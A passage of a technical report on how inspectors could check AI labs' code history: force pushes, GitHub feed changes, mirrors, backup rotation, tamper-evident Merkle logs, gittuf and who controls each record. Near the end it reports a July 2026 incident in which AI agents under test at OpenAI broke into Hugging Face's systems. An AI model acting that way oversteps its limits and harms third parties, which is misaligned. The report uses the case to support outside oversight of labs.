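The scan also misses most kinds of rewrite. Truffle Security's *Force Push Secret Scanner* (2025) explains that the data leaves out force pushes that add new commits. The rewording of b72c added three commits (e905, f61a and 9b37), so the scan would have missed it even in a public repository. Amending or rebasing a branch normally adds commits too. The company looked only for force pushes that add no commits because they are a likely sign of a leaked password, and because finding every force push would have meant cloning each repository.

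### Changes to the feed in 2025

GitHub's *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API, Atom feed* announced that from 30 January 2025 the feed would go back only 30 days instead of 90. GitHub advised anyone who needed older events to export them daily or weekly. An inspector looking on 1 June 2026 for a push made on 12 March would have found it in the feed under the old limit, but under the new one it would have disappeared around 11 April. The change does not affect events that GH Archive had already saved, but if its collection program fails for more than a month, GH Archive can no longer fill the whole gap from the feed.

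On 7 October 2025 GitHub removed the commit summaries and counts from push events. GitHub explained that producing these details required slow requests to other systems and that events had sometimes taken up to eight hours to appear. In *Breaking OSCI*, the developer ihrigb compared an event from the day of the change with one from three weeks later. The later event contained the same short list of fields that GitHub now documents.

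| Part of a push event | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Branch or tag (ref) | Yes | Yes |
| Hash before the push | Yes | Yes |
| Hash after the push | Yes | Yes |
| Hash, author and message of individual commits | Yes | No |
| Number of commits | Yes | No |
| Force push flag | No | No |

Ayrey and Leon noted that the feed saved only the first ten commits of a push, so its list of individual commits was never guaranteed to be complete. Losing that list still matters when a developer pushes several commits at once. If mchen first pushed c48d and d05e together, a new event would contain only the hash d05e. An investigator could get c48d by fetching d05e and reading its parent, as long as someone still has d05e.

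Brizinov's original test doesn't work on new events, because they no longer include a commit list. A program that treated the missing list as an empty one would wrongly flag every push. The events still include the hashes from before and after the push, so an investigator can use GitHub to check whether the old commit is an ancestor of the new one. If it isn't, the push dropped at least one commit from the branch. Unlike the original, this test would also find the rewording of b72c.

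However, it needs at least one request per push. ihrigb, whose software read authors' email addresses from the feed, rejected this kind of replacement because of the number of requests. *GitHub Commit Ingestion Breaking Change*, from Harness, which sells tools for measuring software teams, describes a similar problem. Harness' product temporarily stopped collecting commits made outside pull requests, until the company found a workaround and filled in the missing data. According to Brizinov, GitHub allows a registered user 5,000 requests an hour. That is far too few to cover all of GitHub, but an inspector could check 10,000 pushes to a lab's public repositories in two hours.

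Some rewrites can be detected from the archived events without making any requests. If one event moves main from c48d to d05e and the next moves it back to c48d, the second push must have dropped d05e, because the branch returned to an earlier hash. If an event's starting hash differs from the ending hash of the previous event on that branch, at least one push is missing from the archive.

The feed covers only a lab's public repositories. When a lab makes a private repository public, the feed records the date of that change but no earlier pushes. GitHub also gives signed-in users a feed of events from their own account and their organisation, with a field that marks whether each event is public. A lab can probably use this feed to export recent pushes to private repositories, but the 30-day limit applies there too.

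### Mirrors of private code

For private code, the inspector depends on copies that the lab, its employees or its suppliers have made. One common kind is a mirror, a copy of a repository that a program regularly updates. Companies use mirrors to speed up downloads for distant offices or to keep working when the main code host is down. Elastic's *High Number of Protected Branch Force Pushes by User*, a guide to a security alert, advises investigators to rebuild overwritten history from hashes in the audit log or from local mirrors.

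However, a mirror can reproduce the deletion, because an ordinary Git mirror copies every change to the original's refs, including force pushes. A mirror that updates hourly fetches the three new commits at 17:00 on 12 March and moves its main branch to 9b37. From then on, a clone of the mirror gives the same history as a clone of the original, so comparing the two does not reveal the deletion.

The old commits stay in the mirror's storage for a while, but they may disappear sooner than from a developer's machine. Like the shared repository on a server, a mirror has no reflog by default, so only the two-week rule protects unreachable commits. If the mirror fetched commit d05e on 11 March, Git could delete it from 25 March onward. An inspector who learns of a mirror within those two weeks should ask its operator to suspend housekeeping and copy the storage.

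The lab can configure a mirror to keep old versions, either by refusing any update that drops commits or by saving the old tip under a dated name before moving the branch. This usually takes little space, because both versions of the history share their unchanged files. In mchen's case, the mirror would need to store only three extra commits. If the code host notifies the mirror after every push, the mirror will normally have a copy of even a commit that was removed after ten minutes.

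A replica is less useful than such a mirror. Code hosts use replicas, which are live copies of a server's disks, to keep the service running when a machine fails. A replica repeats every change almost at once, including deletions by garbage collection, so it rarely contains anything the main server has lost.

### Developers' clones

A developer's clone doesn't follow the server as closely. When a colleague who has the old history fetches the new one, Git updates its record of the server's main branch but leaves the colleague's own branch at d05e. The reflog also shows the move from d05e to 9b37. If the colleague merges the two versions by mistake and pushes the result, b72c returns to the server.

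On a large team, somebody is likely to have a copy of a given commit. If 20 people each fetch once a day at unrelated times, the chance that all of them miss a commit that lasted six hours is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. The real chance is higher because people fetch at similar times, such as the start of the working day. A fetch also copies the commit only if it includes that branch. Nobody else may be interested in a researcher's private experiment, and some teams fetch only main to save time.

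Clones can also be incomplete. A shallow clone contains only the most recent commits, and a partial clone can contain the commits without the files, which Git downloads only when needed. An inspector may find d05e on a laptop and still be unable to read the training script. Companies often wipe laptops when employees leave, and AI agents often work in temporary copies that the system deletes at the end of each task. A lab where agents do most of the work may have fewer lasting clones than the size of its code suggests.

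### How backup rotation sets the time limit

A backup is a dated copy that stays the same when the original changes. Some labs run their own backups, and others pay an outside service to copy every repository from the code host on a schedule, often with the pull requests and comments. Such a service normally downloads through Git, so it gets the current refs and the commits reachable from them, but not unreachable commits. A lab with its own server can instead copy the disks, including any unreachable commits still stored there.

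Storage costs money, so most organisations delete old backups in rotation. They may keep many recent copies and a few older ones, for example daily backups for two weeks, weekly backups for eight weeks and monthly backups for a year. The table applies this schedule to mchen's repository. Backups run at 2:00, with weekly ones on Sundays and monthly ones on the first of the month. In this example, a1f3, b72c and c48d were on main by the end of February, mchen pushed d05e on 11 March, and no hidden ref protects the old commits.

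| Backup | Deleted on | If it copies branches | If it copies the disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 1 March | 1 March 2027 | Old history up to c48d | Old history up to c48d |
| Daily, 12 March | 26 March 2026 | Old history up to d05e | Old history up to d05e |
| Weekly, 15 March | 10 May 2026 | New history only | Both histories |
| Weekly, 22 March | 17 May 2026 | New history only | Both histories |
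| Monthly, 1 April | 1 April 2027 | New history only | New history, and the old one if housekeeping hasn't removed it |

An inspector who arrives on 1 June can read b72c in the backup of 1 March and confirm that only its message changed. If the backups copy branches, d05e is gone. Only the backup from the morning of the force push contained it, and the lab deleted that backup in March under its normal schedule. An inspector who arrived ten weeks earlier could still have found d05e there.

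Backup rotation is more likely to preserve commits that stayed on a branch for a long time. A three-month project will appear in several monthly backups, while a two-day experiment may appear in only one or two daily copies and be gone within weeks, unless a legal order has stopped the rotation.

The lab's written schedule may differ from what its systems did. Backup jobs fail, and a repository created last month may not be on the backup list yet. Backup software usually keeps a catalogue of completed jobs with their dates and sizes, which may outlast the backups. An inspector can use it to check whether a backup from 12 March ever existed and when the software deleted it. Restoring one old backup is also a useful test, since a lab may discover only then that its copies are unreadable or that it has lost the encryption key.

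### Write-once storage and offline copies

Write-once storage prevents users from changing or deleting a file before a set date. Banks and other regulated companies use it for records they must keep for several years. Amazon's storage service, for example, has a compliance mode in which even the customer's main administrator can't delete a protected file early, and a weaker governance mode in which users with a special permission can. An inspector should ask which mode the lab uses and since when. The inspector should also ask who controls the storage account, because the protection lasts only while the account stays open.

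If the lab's daily backups went to write-once storage with a five-year retention period, the copy of 12 March would be available until 2031. But the storage protects only the data it receives, so if the backup program skipped a repository or ran after a rewrite, the copy would be incomplete. A long retention period also makes it hard to erase personal data that someone committed by mistake, so an agreement that required write-once backups would need a rule for such cases.

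Offline copies are on tapes or disks that no computer can reach until somebody connects them. Companies make them mainly to protect against attackers who encrypt or delete everything on the network. A cleanup job or a rewrite that spreads through every connected system can't affect them. Companies tend to make them less often than online backups because someone has to handle the tapes. If a tape is made every 30 days, a commit that was reachable for six hours has less than a 1% chance of being on one, unless the tape also contains unreachable commits.

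An old tape may need a drive or a program that the lab no longer has. Its label is also weak evidence of its date, since anyone can write a label. If an outside company collects the tapes, its receipts can confirm when a particular tape left the building. The inspector can check the content separately. If a CI log contains the hash d05e and a tape contains a commit whose full hash begins with d05e, the commit on the tape is the one that CI built, even if the label is wrong.

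## Logs designed to reveal later changes

Most logs are ordinary files or database rows that the server's administrators can edit. If a lab runs its own code host, an administrator could change the push log entry for mchen's force push without leaving any sign of the change in the file. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) notes that users can't check a code host's audit log for themselves, so they have to trust the software, the servers and the administrators.

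Logs run by an outside company have a milder form of the same weakness. Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in a customer's cloud account, comes with digests for checking the log files, but Amazon produces them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on logging the actions of AI agents, points out that this arrangement fails if the log's operator is a party to the dispute. Amazon also develops AI models, so an inspector checking its research would need other evidence.

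Cryptographers have designed logs that reveal when an administrator has edited an entry, though the logs can't prevent the edit. They work only if somebody outside the administrator's control has kept a short value computed from the log before the edit.

### From a hash chain to a Merkle tree

The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n)

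Git's commits form a hash chain because each commit contains the hashes of its parents. If an administrator changes entry 3 of a five-entry log built this way, the hashes of entries 3, 4 and 5 all change, and anyone who saved the old hash of entry 5 can detect the change.

A hash chain is weak evidence unless an outsider keeps a copy of its latest hash. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety screen for AI systems that design genetic sequences, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. Whoever controls both the log and the program that checks it can recompute the chain from any point. They can also remove entries from the end, because the first three entries of a five-entry chain still form a valid chain. The outsider should therefore record the number of entries as well as the latest hash.

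Hash chains are also slow to check. To confirm that entry 3 belongs to a chain of a million entries, an inspector needs every later entry, and a lab may not want to show them all.

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, and so on until only one hash, the root, is left. Suppose a log has eight push records and the inspector wants to confirm that record 6 is among them. The lab supplies the record and three hashes, which together make up an inclusion proof:

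| Step | The lab supplies | The inspector computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record 6 | The hash of record 6 |
| 2 | The hash of record 5 | The hash for records 5 and 6 |
| 3 | The hash for records 7 and 8 | The hash for records 5 to 8 |
| 4 | The hash for records 1 to 4 | The root |

If the result matches the root the inspector already has, record 6 was in the log when the lab computed that root. The inspector can check this without seeing the other seven records.

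Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, because log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 640 bytes. A billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

As a log grows, a consistency proof shows the inspector that nobody changed the old entries while adding new ones. Suppose the inspector received a root on Monday, when the log had four records, and another on Tuesday, when it had eight. The lab supplies the hash for records 5 to 8. The inspector hashes it together with Monday's root, and if the result is Tuesday's root, the first four records are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Other log sizes may need several hashes, but the proof stays short.

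### Outside witnesses

An operator can still keep two versions of a log and show a different root to each reader. Both versions would pass every check described so far, and the readers would discover the deception only by comparing their roots.

Certificate Transparency is a system of public Merkle tree logs for the certificates that identify websites. A log operator may accept a certificate with a promise to add it to the log within a fixed time. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) shows that anyone who looks up an accepted certificate after that time will always find it if the operator is honest, but may not if the operator is dishonest.

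The usual remedy is a witness, an independent party that receives each new root, checks that it is consistent with the last one and signs it. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), the designers of Certificate Transparency suggested that users exchange roots but left the method for later. Other researchers then proposed that a group of witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it. Under an international agreement, inspectors from several countries could act as witnesses, and a lab could keep two versions of its log only if enough of them colluded with it.

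### Signed pushes and kernel.org's public log

Signed pushes make individual Git push records harder to fake. A signature on a commit doesn't cover the branch, so someone else could push a signed experimental commit to main and the signature would still be valid. *Signed git pushes*, a post on a blog site for Linux kernel developers, explains that developers can therefore sign the push as well. The push certificate contains the ref, the hashes before and after the push, the server's address, the time, and a one-time number that the server issued. The number helps the server recognise an old certificate if someone resends it.

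A certificate for mchen's force push would connect mchen's signing key to the move from d05e to 9b37. An administrator without that key couldn't produce it, so it is better evidence than an account name in a push log. But the server can withhold certificates or present old ones with an old version of the history. The one-time number is also weak evidence of the date, because an outsider needs a secret stored on the server to check it, and anyone with that secret can generate more numbers.

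Most public code hosts have signed pushes turned off. The main exception is kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code. It has supported signed pushes since November 2020, when it also began publishing a log of every push to its public repositories. Each entry contains the account, the repository, the hashes before and after the push, the new commits and any push certificate. The site copies the log to servers around the world and invites others to clone it. Its page on the *Gitolite transparency log* warns that several staff members with server access could fake a push record, and recommends signing as a protection.

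Few developers followed that advice at first. *Monitoring the kernel.org Transparency Log for a year* (Linderud, 2022) describes a program that monitored the log from outside and checked the signatures. The program found all 14,199 commits between Linux 5.16 and 5.17 in the log, but valid signatures covered only 2,239 of them, or about 16%. For version 5.10, it found only 6,305 of 17,467 commits because signed logging had just begun.

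The kernel.org log is a Git repository, so its commits form a hash chain. Linderud notes that a monitor has to replay the whole log to prove that a particular commit is in it.

### The reference state log and gittuf

Developers can't use push certificates to check whether the server has shown them the latest version. Git doesn't sign refs, so a server can present an old commit as the tip of main. Every signature will be valid, but a recent security fix may be missing. *On omitting commits and committing omissions* (Torres-Arias, Ammula and colleagues, 2016) confirmed that this and similar attacks worked on a standard Git server and on popular code hosts, including GitHub and GitLab.

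"On Omitting Commits and Committing Omissions" (2016) proposed a reference state log, which developers maintain together on a separate branch. With each push, the developer adds a signed entry that contains the branch name, the new commit hash and the hash of the previous entry. Colleagues' machines check the log whenever they fetch or push. If the server moves main back from 9b37 to c48d, the latest entry will still contain 9b37 and the check will fail.

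The log also records fetches. Each developer who fetches leaves a random number on the server, and the next push entry includes the numbers left since the previous entry. If the server hides a new push from a developer, the hidden entry will lack that developer's number, which exposes the deception if the entry appears later. The researchers' prototype needed only 86 lines of scripts on each developer's machine and no changes to the server. If only some developers use it, pushes by the others are unprotected until somebody adds another entry.

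The successor to this design is gittuf, which adds rules about who may change each branch or folder and how many people must approve. It also has a procedure for force pushes. After mchen's, the log would contain:

1. the original entry for main at d05e, signed by whoever pushed it
2. a signed note that cancels that entry, with a message
3. a new signed entry for main at 9b37

An inspector would see from this log that someone rewrote the history and could read the stated reason. Like a push log, the log contains hashes but no code.

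Yelgundhalli and colleagues explain that if a code host drops an entry, the developer who made it will notice. The host would have to forge developers' signatures to maintain two versions of the log. This reasoning depends on the host and the developers being separate parties, and on at least one honest person checking the log. In a lab, the same employer may run the server, issue the signing keys and manage everyone who checks the log. An inspector who regularly fetches the log would be independent and would have an old copy to compare with later ones.

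In tests on the repositories of Git and Kubernetes, a large cloud computing project, gittuf added less than 4% to storage and took under 0.6 seconds on average to check each push. Adoption is still limited. In early 2025, its users included some open-source projects, and Bloomberg was piloting it. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) calls on code hosts to build gittuf in, because when a developer merges a pull request on the website, the code host makes the change without a signing key that gittuf recognises.

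### SLSA's rules for retained history

SLSA's *Source* requires the code host, at the second level, to record every change to a ref, with the time, the person and the new commit. The host must also block force pushes and issue a provenance attestation for each new version at the time of the change. A lab that met this level for its main branch could not have accepted mchen's force push, even though the push changed only a commit message.

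The rules allow removals that the law or privacy requires, but the organisation must document its process for them. SLSA recommends logging each removal and requiring two people to approve it, but the organisation may keep the log private. An inspector would need access to that log to tell a permitted removal from a breach of the rules.

An organisation can adopt the requirements for one branch and not another, and the requirements cover only changes made after adoption. So a lab could truthfully claim the second level for its main branch while researchers rewrite experimental branches every day. An inspector should ask which branches the claim covers and from which commit. A lab that hosts its own code would still need an outside witness.

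### What Sigstore's log contains

Sigstore is a free service for signing software. Its public log, Rekor, is a Merkle tree of signing events. An entry normally contains the digest of the signed file, the signature, and the signer's public key or certificate. If GitHub's CI service signs a build, the certificate also identifies the repository and the commit hash. A public entry could therefore show that somebody built d05e, but not that d05e was ever the tip of main.

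Attestations for private repositories usually don't enter this log. GitHub's attestation service uses Sigstore's public log for public repositories, but for private ones it uses a separate Sigstore installation that has no public log. A lab that runs Sigstore's signing tools directly may create public entries for private work unless it changes the settings, and those entries could reveal the name of a secret project. A lab therefore has good reason to avoid the public log, and an inspector shouldn't draw conclusions from the absence of entries.

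The table compares the five systems.

| System | Who signs | What it records | What it can reveal | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push certificate | The developer who pushes | One ref change | A push record that the server's staff invented | Off on most public code hosts |
| kernel.org log | Developers, optionally | Every push to its public repositories | Later changes to the log, if others have copies | In operation since 2020 |
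| gittuf | Developers and automated accounts | Ref changes, rules and approvals | A server that hides or reverses a push | Some open-source projects and a company pilot |
| SLSA source attestation | The code host | How each version reached a branch | A version that bypassed the required process | Voluntary |
| Sigstore's public log | Whoever signs the software, and Sigstore for the log | Signing events | Later changes to a logged signature | Mainly public software |

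### Depositing a commitment with an inspector

A lab may not want to give an inspector all its push records, since they contain employees' names and hints about unreleased products. It can instead deposit a commitment, a short value computed from the records that doesn't reveal them but won't match if anyone later changes them.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a scheme for a possible agreement on North Korea's nuclear disarmament. The United States would want a complete list of nuclear sites at the start, but North Korea would fear that the list could be used to plan an attack. Under the scheme, North Korea would write the complete list, hand over only its Merkle root, a hash that can be used to detect later changes to the list, and reveal individual sites as negotiations progressed.

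The scheme covers a map of North Korea with a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart. Each point has an entry in the tree containing a commitment either to information about a site or to "nothing here". The researchers expect only 100 to 200 real sites. Before an inspection, North Korea would reveal the entry for one point, and the inspectors would check it against the root and then visit. An entry can also have layers, so that North Korea can reveal the type of site first and the number of warheads later.

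Each entry includes a random number from North Korea, which stops others from testing guesses about the entry's contents against the hash. The entry also includes a random number from the inspectors, which shows that North Korea created the entry after receiving that number.

If the United States suspected a site that North Korea had not revealed, it could name the coordinates and ask to see the entry for them. If the entry read "nothing here", inspectors would have to visit the location to check.

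Scher cites this work's brief suggestion that labs could keep a signed ledger of their code for later audit, but doesn't describe a design.

### One root hash each night

Suppose an agreement requires a lab to deposit the root of its push records every midnight. On 12 March 2026, the lab's code host receives 1,000 pushes, including mchen's. The procedure could work like this:

1. The lab adds a secret random number to each push record and hashes the two together.
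2. It builds a Merkle tree from the 1,000 hashes and sends the inspector the root and the number of records.
3. The inspector signs and dates a receipt, and passes the root to the other witnesses.
4. A year later, the inspector asks for record 612, which turns out to be mchen's force push.
5. The lab hands over that record, its random number and ten other hashes.
6. The inspector recomputes the root and compares it with the one from 12 March 2026.

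Ten hashes are enough because ten levels of pairing cover up to 1,024 records. The proof is 320 bytes and reveals nothing about the other 999 records except that they exist. The inspector has to store only 365 roots a year, or less than 12 kilobytes.

The inspector should choose which records to open, since a lab that chose for itself could pick harmless ones. The lab also has to keep every record and random number, because nobody can recover them from the root. If the lab has lost 10 of the 1,000 records and the inspector asks for 100 at random, there is about a 65% chance that the request includes at least one lost record.

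An inspector who knows the time of a push but not its record number has a harder task, because the lab could claim that no such record exists. To solve this, the lab could borrow the idea of the map grid and reserve a place in the tree for every minute of the day in each repository, entering "no push" in the empty ones. With 1,000 repositories, this makes 1.44 million places a day, but a proof still needs only 21 hashes.

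Suppose an outside CI vendor's log shows a build of d05e that started after a push at 09:01 on 11 March. The inspector asks the lab to open its entry for that repository and minute. If the entry records no push, either the vendor's log is wrong or the lab deposited an incomplete record, and the lab can't replace the entry now.

Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several hash functions so that the commitment stays secure if someone breaks one of them. The commit hashes inside the push records normally use SHA-1, and researchers have already produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash. A lab could add a SHA-256 hash of each commit's files to the record so that the deposit doesn't depend on SHA-1 alone.

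### Missing and false entries

The deposit can show that a record hasn't changed since midnight on the day of the push, but not that every event was recorded. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) explains that tamper protection applies only to records a system has generated, so a separate rule has to specify which events must generate one. Numbering the records can help an inspector detect a record lost on the way to the log, but not an event that was never numbered.

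The next table tests the nightly deposit against several possible problems with mchen's push.

| What happened | What the inspector finds a year later |
|---|---|
| An administrator edited the record on 13 March | The recomputed root doesn't match |
| The lab lost the record in April | The lab can't open it |
| An administrator edited the record at 18:00 on 12 March, before the deposit | The root matches the edited record |
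| Somebody else used mchen's SSH key | The root matches, but the record names the wrong person |
| The code host didn't record the push | There is no record to open |
| The researcher never pushed the code to this server | There is no record to open |

More frequent deposits would reduce the problem in the third row. With hourly deposits, an administrator would have at most an hour to change a record unnoticed. Push certificates would help too, because the administrator would also need mchen's signing key. Neither measure helps with the last two rows, where the inspector needs evidence from outside the log, such as a CI vendor's records or a colleague's clone.

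Still, the deposit makes it riskier for a lab to leave out a record. The lab has to decide the same night, before it knows whether a supplier, customer or former employee has kept a copy of the commit hash. If a copy turns up a year later, the lab can't add the missing record to the old deposit.

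## Which records a lab controls and which others hold

The holder of a record is the party whose systems store it. Many vendors let their customers delete records or decide when they expire, so a lab may control a record that an outside company holds.

### Four powers over a record

Control over a record involves four powers: storing it, reading it, changing or deleting it, and setting how long the system keeps it before automatically deleting it. Different parties often hold different powers over the same record.

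If the lab uses GitHub's cloud service, GitHub stores the CI log for d05e, but the lab can delete it without asking GitHub. Anyone at the lab with read access to the repository can open the log, and anyone with write access can delete it. If nobody does, it expires after a period that the lab's administrators choose.

The lab has less control over GitHub's audit log than over its CI logs. The owners of the lab's GitHub organization can read and export the audit log's entries, but GitHub decides how long to keep them. An inspector looking for records the lab couldn't have deleted should therefore start with the audit log, which may also show that somebody deleted a CI log.

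The power to set the retention period is easy to overlook because records expire without anyone deleting them by hand. If an administrator shortens the period for build logs in January, thousands of later logs may expire. The inspector should ask what the setting is now and when it last changed.

A lab that uses GitHub Enterprise Server has all four powers. GitHub supplies the software, but the lab stores the audit log. The lab's enterprise owners choose the retention period from a menu and decide whether the log includes Git events such as pushes.

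Turning on Git events can accidentally delete old audit entries, because Git events require a finite retention period. If a lab with six years of entries turns on Git events to help an inspector and changes the retention period from infinite to two years, the server will remove the oldest four years of entries. The lab should export those entries before changing the period. GitHub also notes that Git events don't appear in the audit log's search results, so an inspector who searches there for a push could wrongly conclude that the server didn't record it.

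### Who has each power

The table uses the services described in earlier sections as examples. The vendor stores the records in the vendor-hosted columns, and its staff could in principle delete them regardless of the customer's permissions.

| Record | Vendor-hosted: who can read it | Vendor-hosted: who can delete it | Vendor-hosted: who sets the retention period | Lab-hosted: who has all four powers |
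|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push records | Lab users with read access | The vendor | The vendor | The lab's site administrators |
| Audit log | The lab's owners or administrators | The vendor | The vendor | The lab's enterprise owners and site administrators |
| Replaced commits | Lab users with read access and the hash | The vendor, sometimes at the lab's request | The vendor | The lab's site administrators |
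| Review records | Lab users with read access | Lab users for comments, and on GitLab the project's owners for a whole merge request | Usually nobody, since there is no fixed period | The lab's site administrators and project owners |
| CI logs | Lab users with read access | Lab users with write access | The lab, within the vendor's limits | The lab's CI administrators |
| Artifacts in a private registry | The lab's registry users | The lab | The lab | The lab's registry administrators |
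| Experiment runs | Members of the lab's account | Normally the lab's users | Depends on the contract | The lab's tracker administrators |
| Mirrors | Whoever the operator admits | The operator | The operator | The lab's infrastructure staff |
| Backups | The lab, by restoring a copy | The lab, unless write-once storage prevents it | The lab, through the schedule it chooses | The lab's backup administrators |

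The biggest difference is in the first three rows. A lab that runs its own code host can delete individual push records and audit entries, but a lab that uses a vendor's code host normally can't. The vendor's customer can still usually delete a whole repository or close its account, which affects the records in several rows at once.

Knowing which software a lab uses isn't enough to identify who holds its records. GitLab is developing a new storage system that will run both on its own cloud service and on storage that customers control, including in data centres with no outside network connection. According to GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026), repository data can stay within the customer's infrastructure. An inspector who learns that a lab uses GitLab therefore still has to ask where the disks are and who has administrator access to them.

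### OpenAI's move to its own code host

In March 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was developing an alternative to GitHub. GitHub outages had become more frequent for OpenAI's engineers and other customers, and some stopped work for hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI is building a GitHub competitor that could challenge its biggest investor* described the project as early-stage and probably several months from completion.

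OpenAI now uses such a system. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) described Pando, a Git-compatible backend for its monorepo, a single large repository that combines many projects. Exame's *OpenAI vai comprar Pierre e amplia disputa com GitHub* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the company built Pando in ten weeks and Pando now supports all development in the monorepo. Pando began handling production traffic in April, a month after the first news reports. The March reports didn't name the project, but it was probably Pando, finished sooner than expected.

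An inspector would now have to ask OpenAI, not GitHub, for the monorepo's push records. GitHub may still have commits and logs from before the move, if OpenAI kept that code there and nobody has since deleted it. Pando works with ordinary Git clients, so the move shouldn't have changed any commit hashes. If an outside company has a build log from 2025, the inspector should still be able to look up the log's commit hash in the current repository.

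In November OpenAI also agreed to buy Pierre Computer, which would give it custody of other companies' code. Pierre's Code Storage service keeps Git repositories for software companies, and Infobae's *OpenAI comprará una startup que almacena código para competir con GitHub* (2026) lists the coding platforms Lovable, Bolt and Amp among its users. The purchase still needs regulatory approval, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI to acquire developer tools firm Pierre to expand Codex capabilities*, and existing customers will be able to keep using the service afterwards.

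One of Pierre's founders has described Code Storage as an infrastructure layer without user accounts or review tools. Its records may therefore show which customer's platform changed a repository, but not which person asked for the change. An inspector would need the platform's own records to identify that person.

### Anthropic's replacement for Git

Anthropic has replaced Git in its monorepo with its own version control system, Scion. The Japanese trade publication @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側* reports that Anthropic announced the change on 13 October 2026. The move took five months, during which the number of changes merged each day rose from about 2,500 to more than 30,000.

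Scion's servers carry out every commit, merge and rebase, so they should receive drafts that a developer using Git could have replaced before pushing. But each client keeps only a limited cache of the data it has used, so an inspector is unlikely to find a missing version on a colleague's laptop, which under Git might contain the whole history.

@IT also reports that data in Scion doesn't change once stored. This makes silent edits less likely, but a system that never alters files can still delete them. Anthropic's retention rules for abandoned changes aren't publicly known.

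Old commit hashes may be harder to use because Scion records "changesets" instead of Git commits. Each changeset lists the files that changed and points to their contents. An inspector with the hash d05e from an old build log would probably need a table that pairs Git commits with changesets. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic has kept one.

Anthropic ran several hundred internal Git mirrors at its peak, according to a passage from the company's announcement in Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion*. If Anthropic kept the disk of even one of these old mirrors, an inspector could read the Git history up to that mirror's last update.

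An outside company probably stores Scion's data. The system uses Spanner, a database service that Google developed and sells, and Second Thoughts guesses that the files themselves are in Google's cloud storage. If so, Google has the first of the four powers and may have little of the others. A cloud customer can normally delete its own data, and the provider can't read data encrypted with a key that only the customer has. Google could still have logs of when someone deleted a file.

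Anthropic keeps some of its code outside the monorepo. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* describes a separate repository for Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, where the team still uses pull requests. The article doesn't name the repository's host. Low-risk changes there need no human approval, so the review record for some of them may list only automated reviewers.

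### Google, Meta and the remaining unknowns

Google and Meta have used in-house systems for longer. Google stores its code in Piper, which it built to replace an overloaded server running Perforce, a commercial product. Graphite, which sells code review tools, says Google had to switch completely because it wanted a single authoritative copy of its code. An inspector can therefore more easily tell where to look, but no outside code host has a second copy of the push records.

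Meta's *Sapling* (2022) explains that the company's source control system, also called Sapling, stores developers' in-progress code as well as the history of all code, and supplies both to the build and test systems. An inspector might therefore find drafts on Meta's servers that a developer using Git would have kept on a laptop. Meta's *Branching in a Sapling Monorepo* (2025) confirms that the company still uses Sapling for its monorepo. Sapling is open source, so an inspector can study part of the design in advance, though Meta's internal settings may differ.

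For all four companies, important facts are missing from these public accounts:

- how long the system keeps replaced or abandoned versions
- which employees can delete them
- where the company stores its CI logs and backups
- whether researchers keep their experiments in the main repository at all

The most important question may be whether the records cover every repository. A lab could keep perfect records of a monorepo while its researchers develop new training methods in small repositories on a separate server. An inspector should ask for a list of every code host and storage account the lab pays for, then compare it with what researchers say they use.

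### Changes of ownership at experiment trackers

CoreWeave, which rents computing capacity to AI companies, bought the experiment tracker Weights & Biases in 2025. That September, CoreWeave said its customers included leading AI labs. It may therefore both run the machines on which a lab trains its models and store the results. This could help an inspector, because CoreWeave might be able to compare a run's start time with its own records of machine use. But one company now owns both sets of records, and it has a commercial reason to keep large customers happy.

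OpenAI announced its purchase of Neptune in December 2025, and Neptune said it would close its service to outside customers over the following months. Any OpenAI runs that Neptune had stored as an outside vendor would now be under OpenAI's control. Other labs that used Neptune had to move their data, and the copy they exported may be the only one left. An inspector who receives such a copy should check whether it includes the saved patches of uncommitted code, since a team that only wanted its charts might not have exported them.

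A lab that installed either product on its own servers already held its runs, so the change of ownership did not necessarily affect them. The inspector should therefore ask where each team kept its runs in each year.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 shows how useful records held outside a lab can be. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had likely carried it out, according to its August technical report.

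Hugging Face and OpenAI had records of different parts of the same events. Hugging Face could see activity on its own servers, which was enough to establish that an attack had taken place. OpenAI had the evaluation records, including the agents' messages to each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's records helped explain what the agents were trying to do, which would have been difficult to work out from Hugging Face's servers alone.

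OpenAI couldn't delete Hugging Face's records or decide when Hugging Face would disclose the attack. If OpenAI had held the only records, the public would have depended on OpenAI to notice the problem and report it. The attack was public knowledge four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, though this doesn't prove that the disclosure led OpenAI to its finding.

Hugging Face was the victim, so it also had a strong reason to investigate, which most outside holders of repository records don't have. A CI vendor whose log contains d05e has no reason to think the hash matters, and will probably let the log expire on schedule unless somebody asks for it in time.

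### When two copies count as one witness

Two records that agree are stronger evidence than one only if the same person couldn't have changed both. Suppose, for illustration, that an administrator has a 10% chance of altering a record under pressure from an employer. If administrators at two unrelated companies each control one record and decide independently, the chance that both records are false is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If one administrator controls both, the chance could be as high as 10%, and the second record adds almost no evidence.

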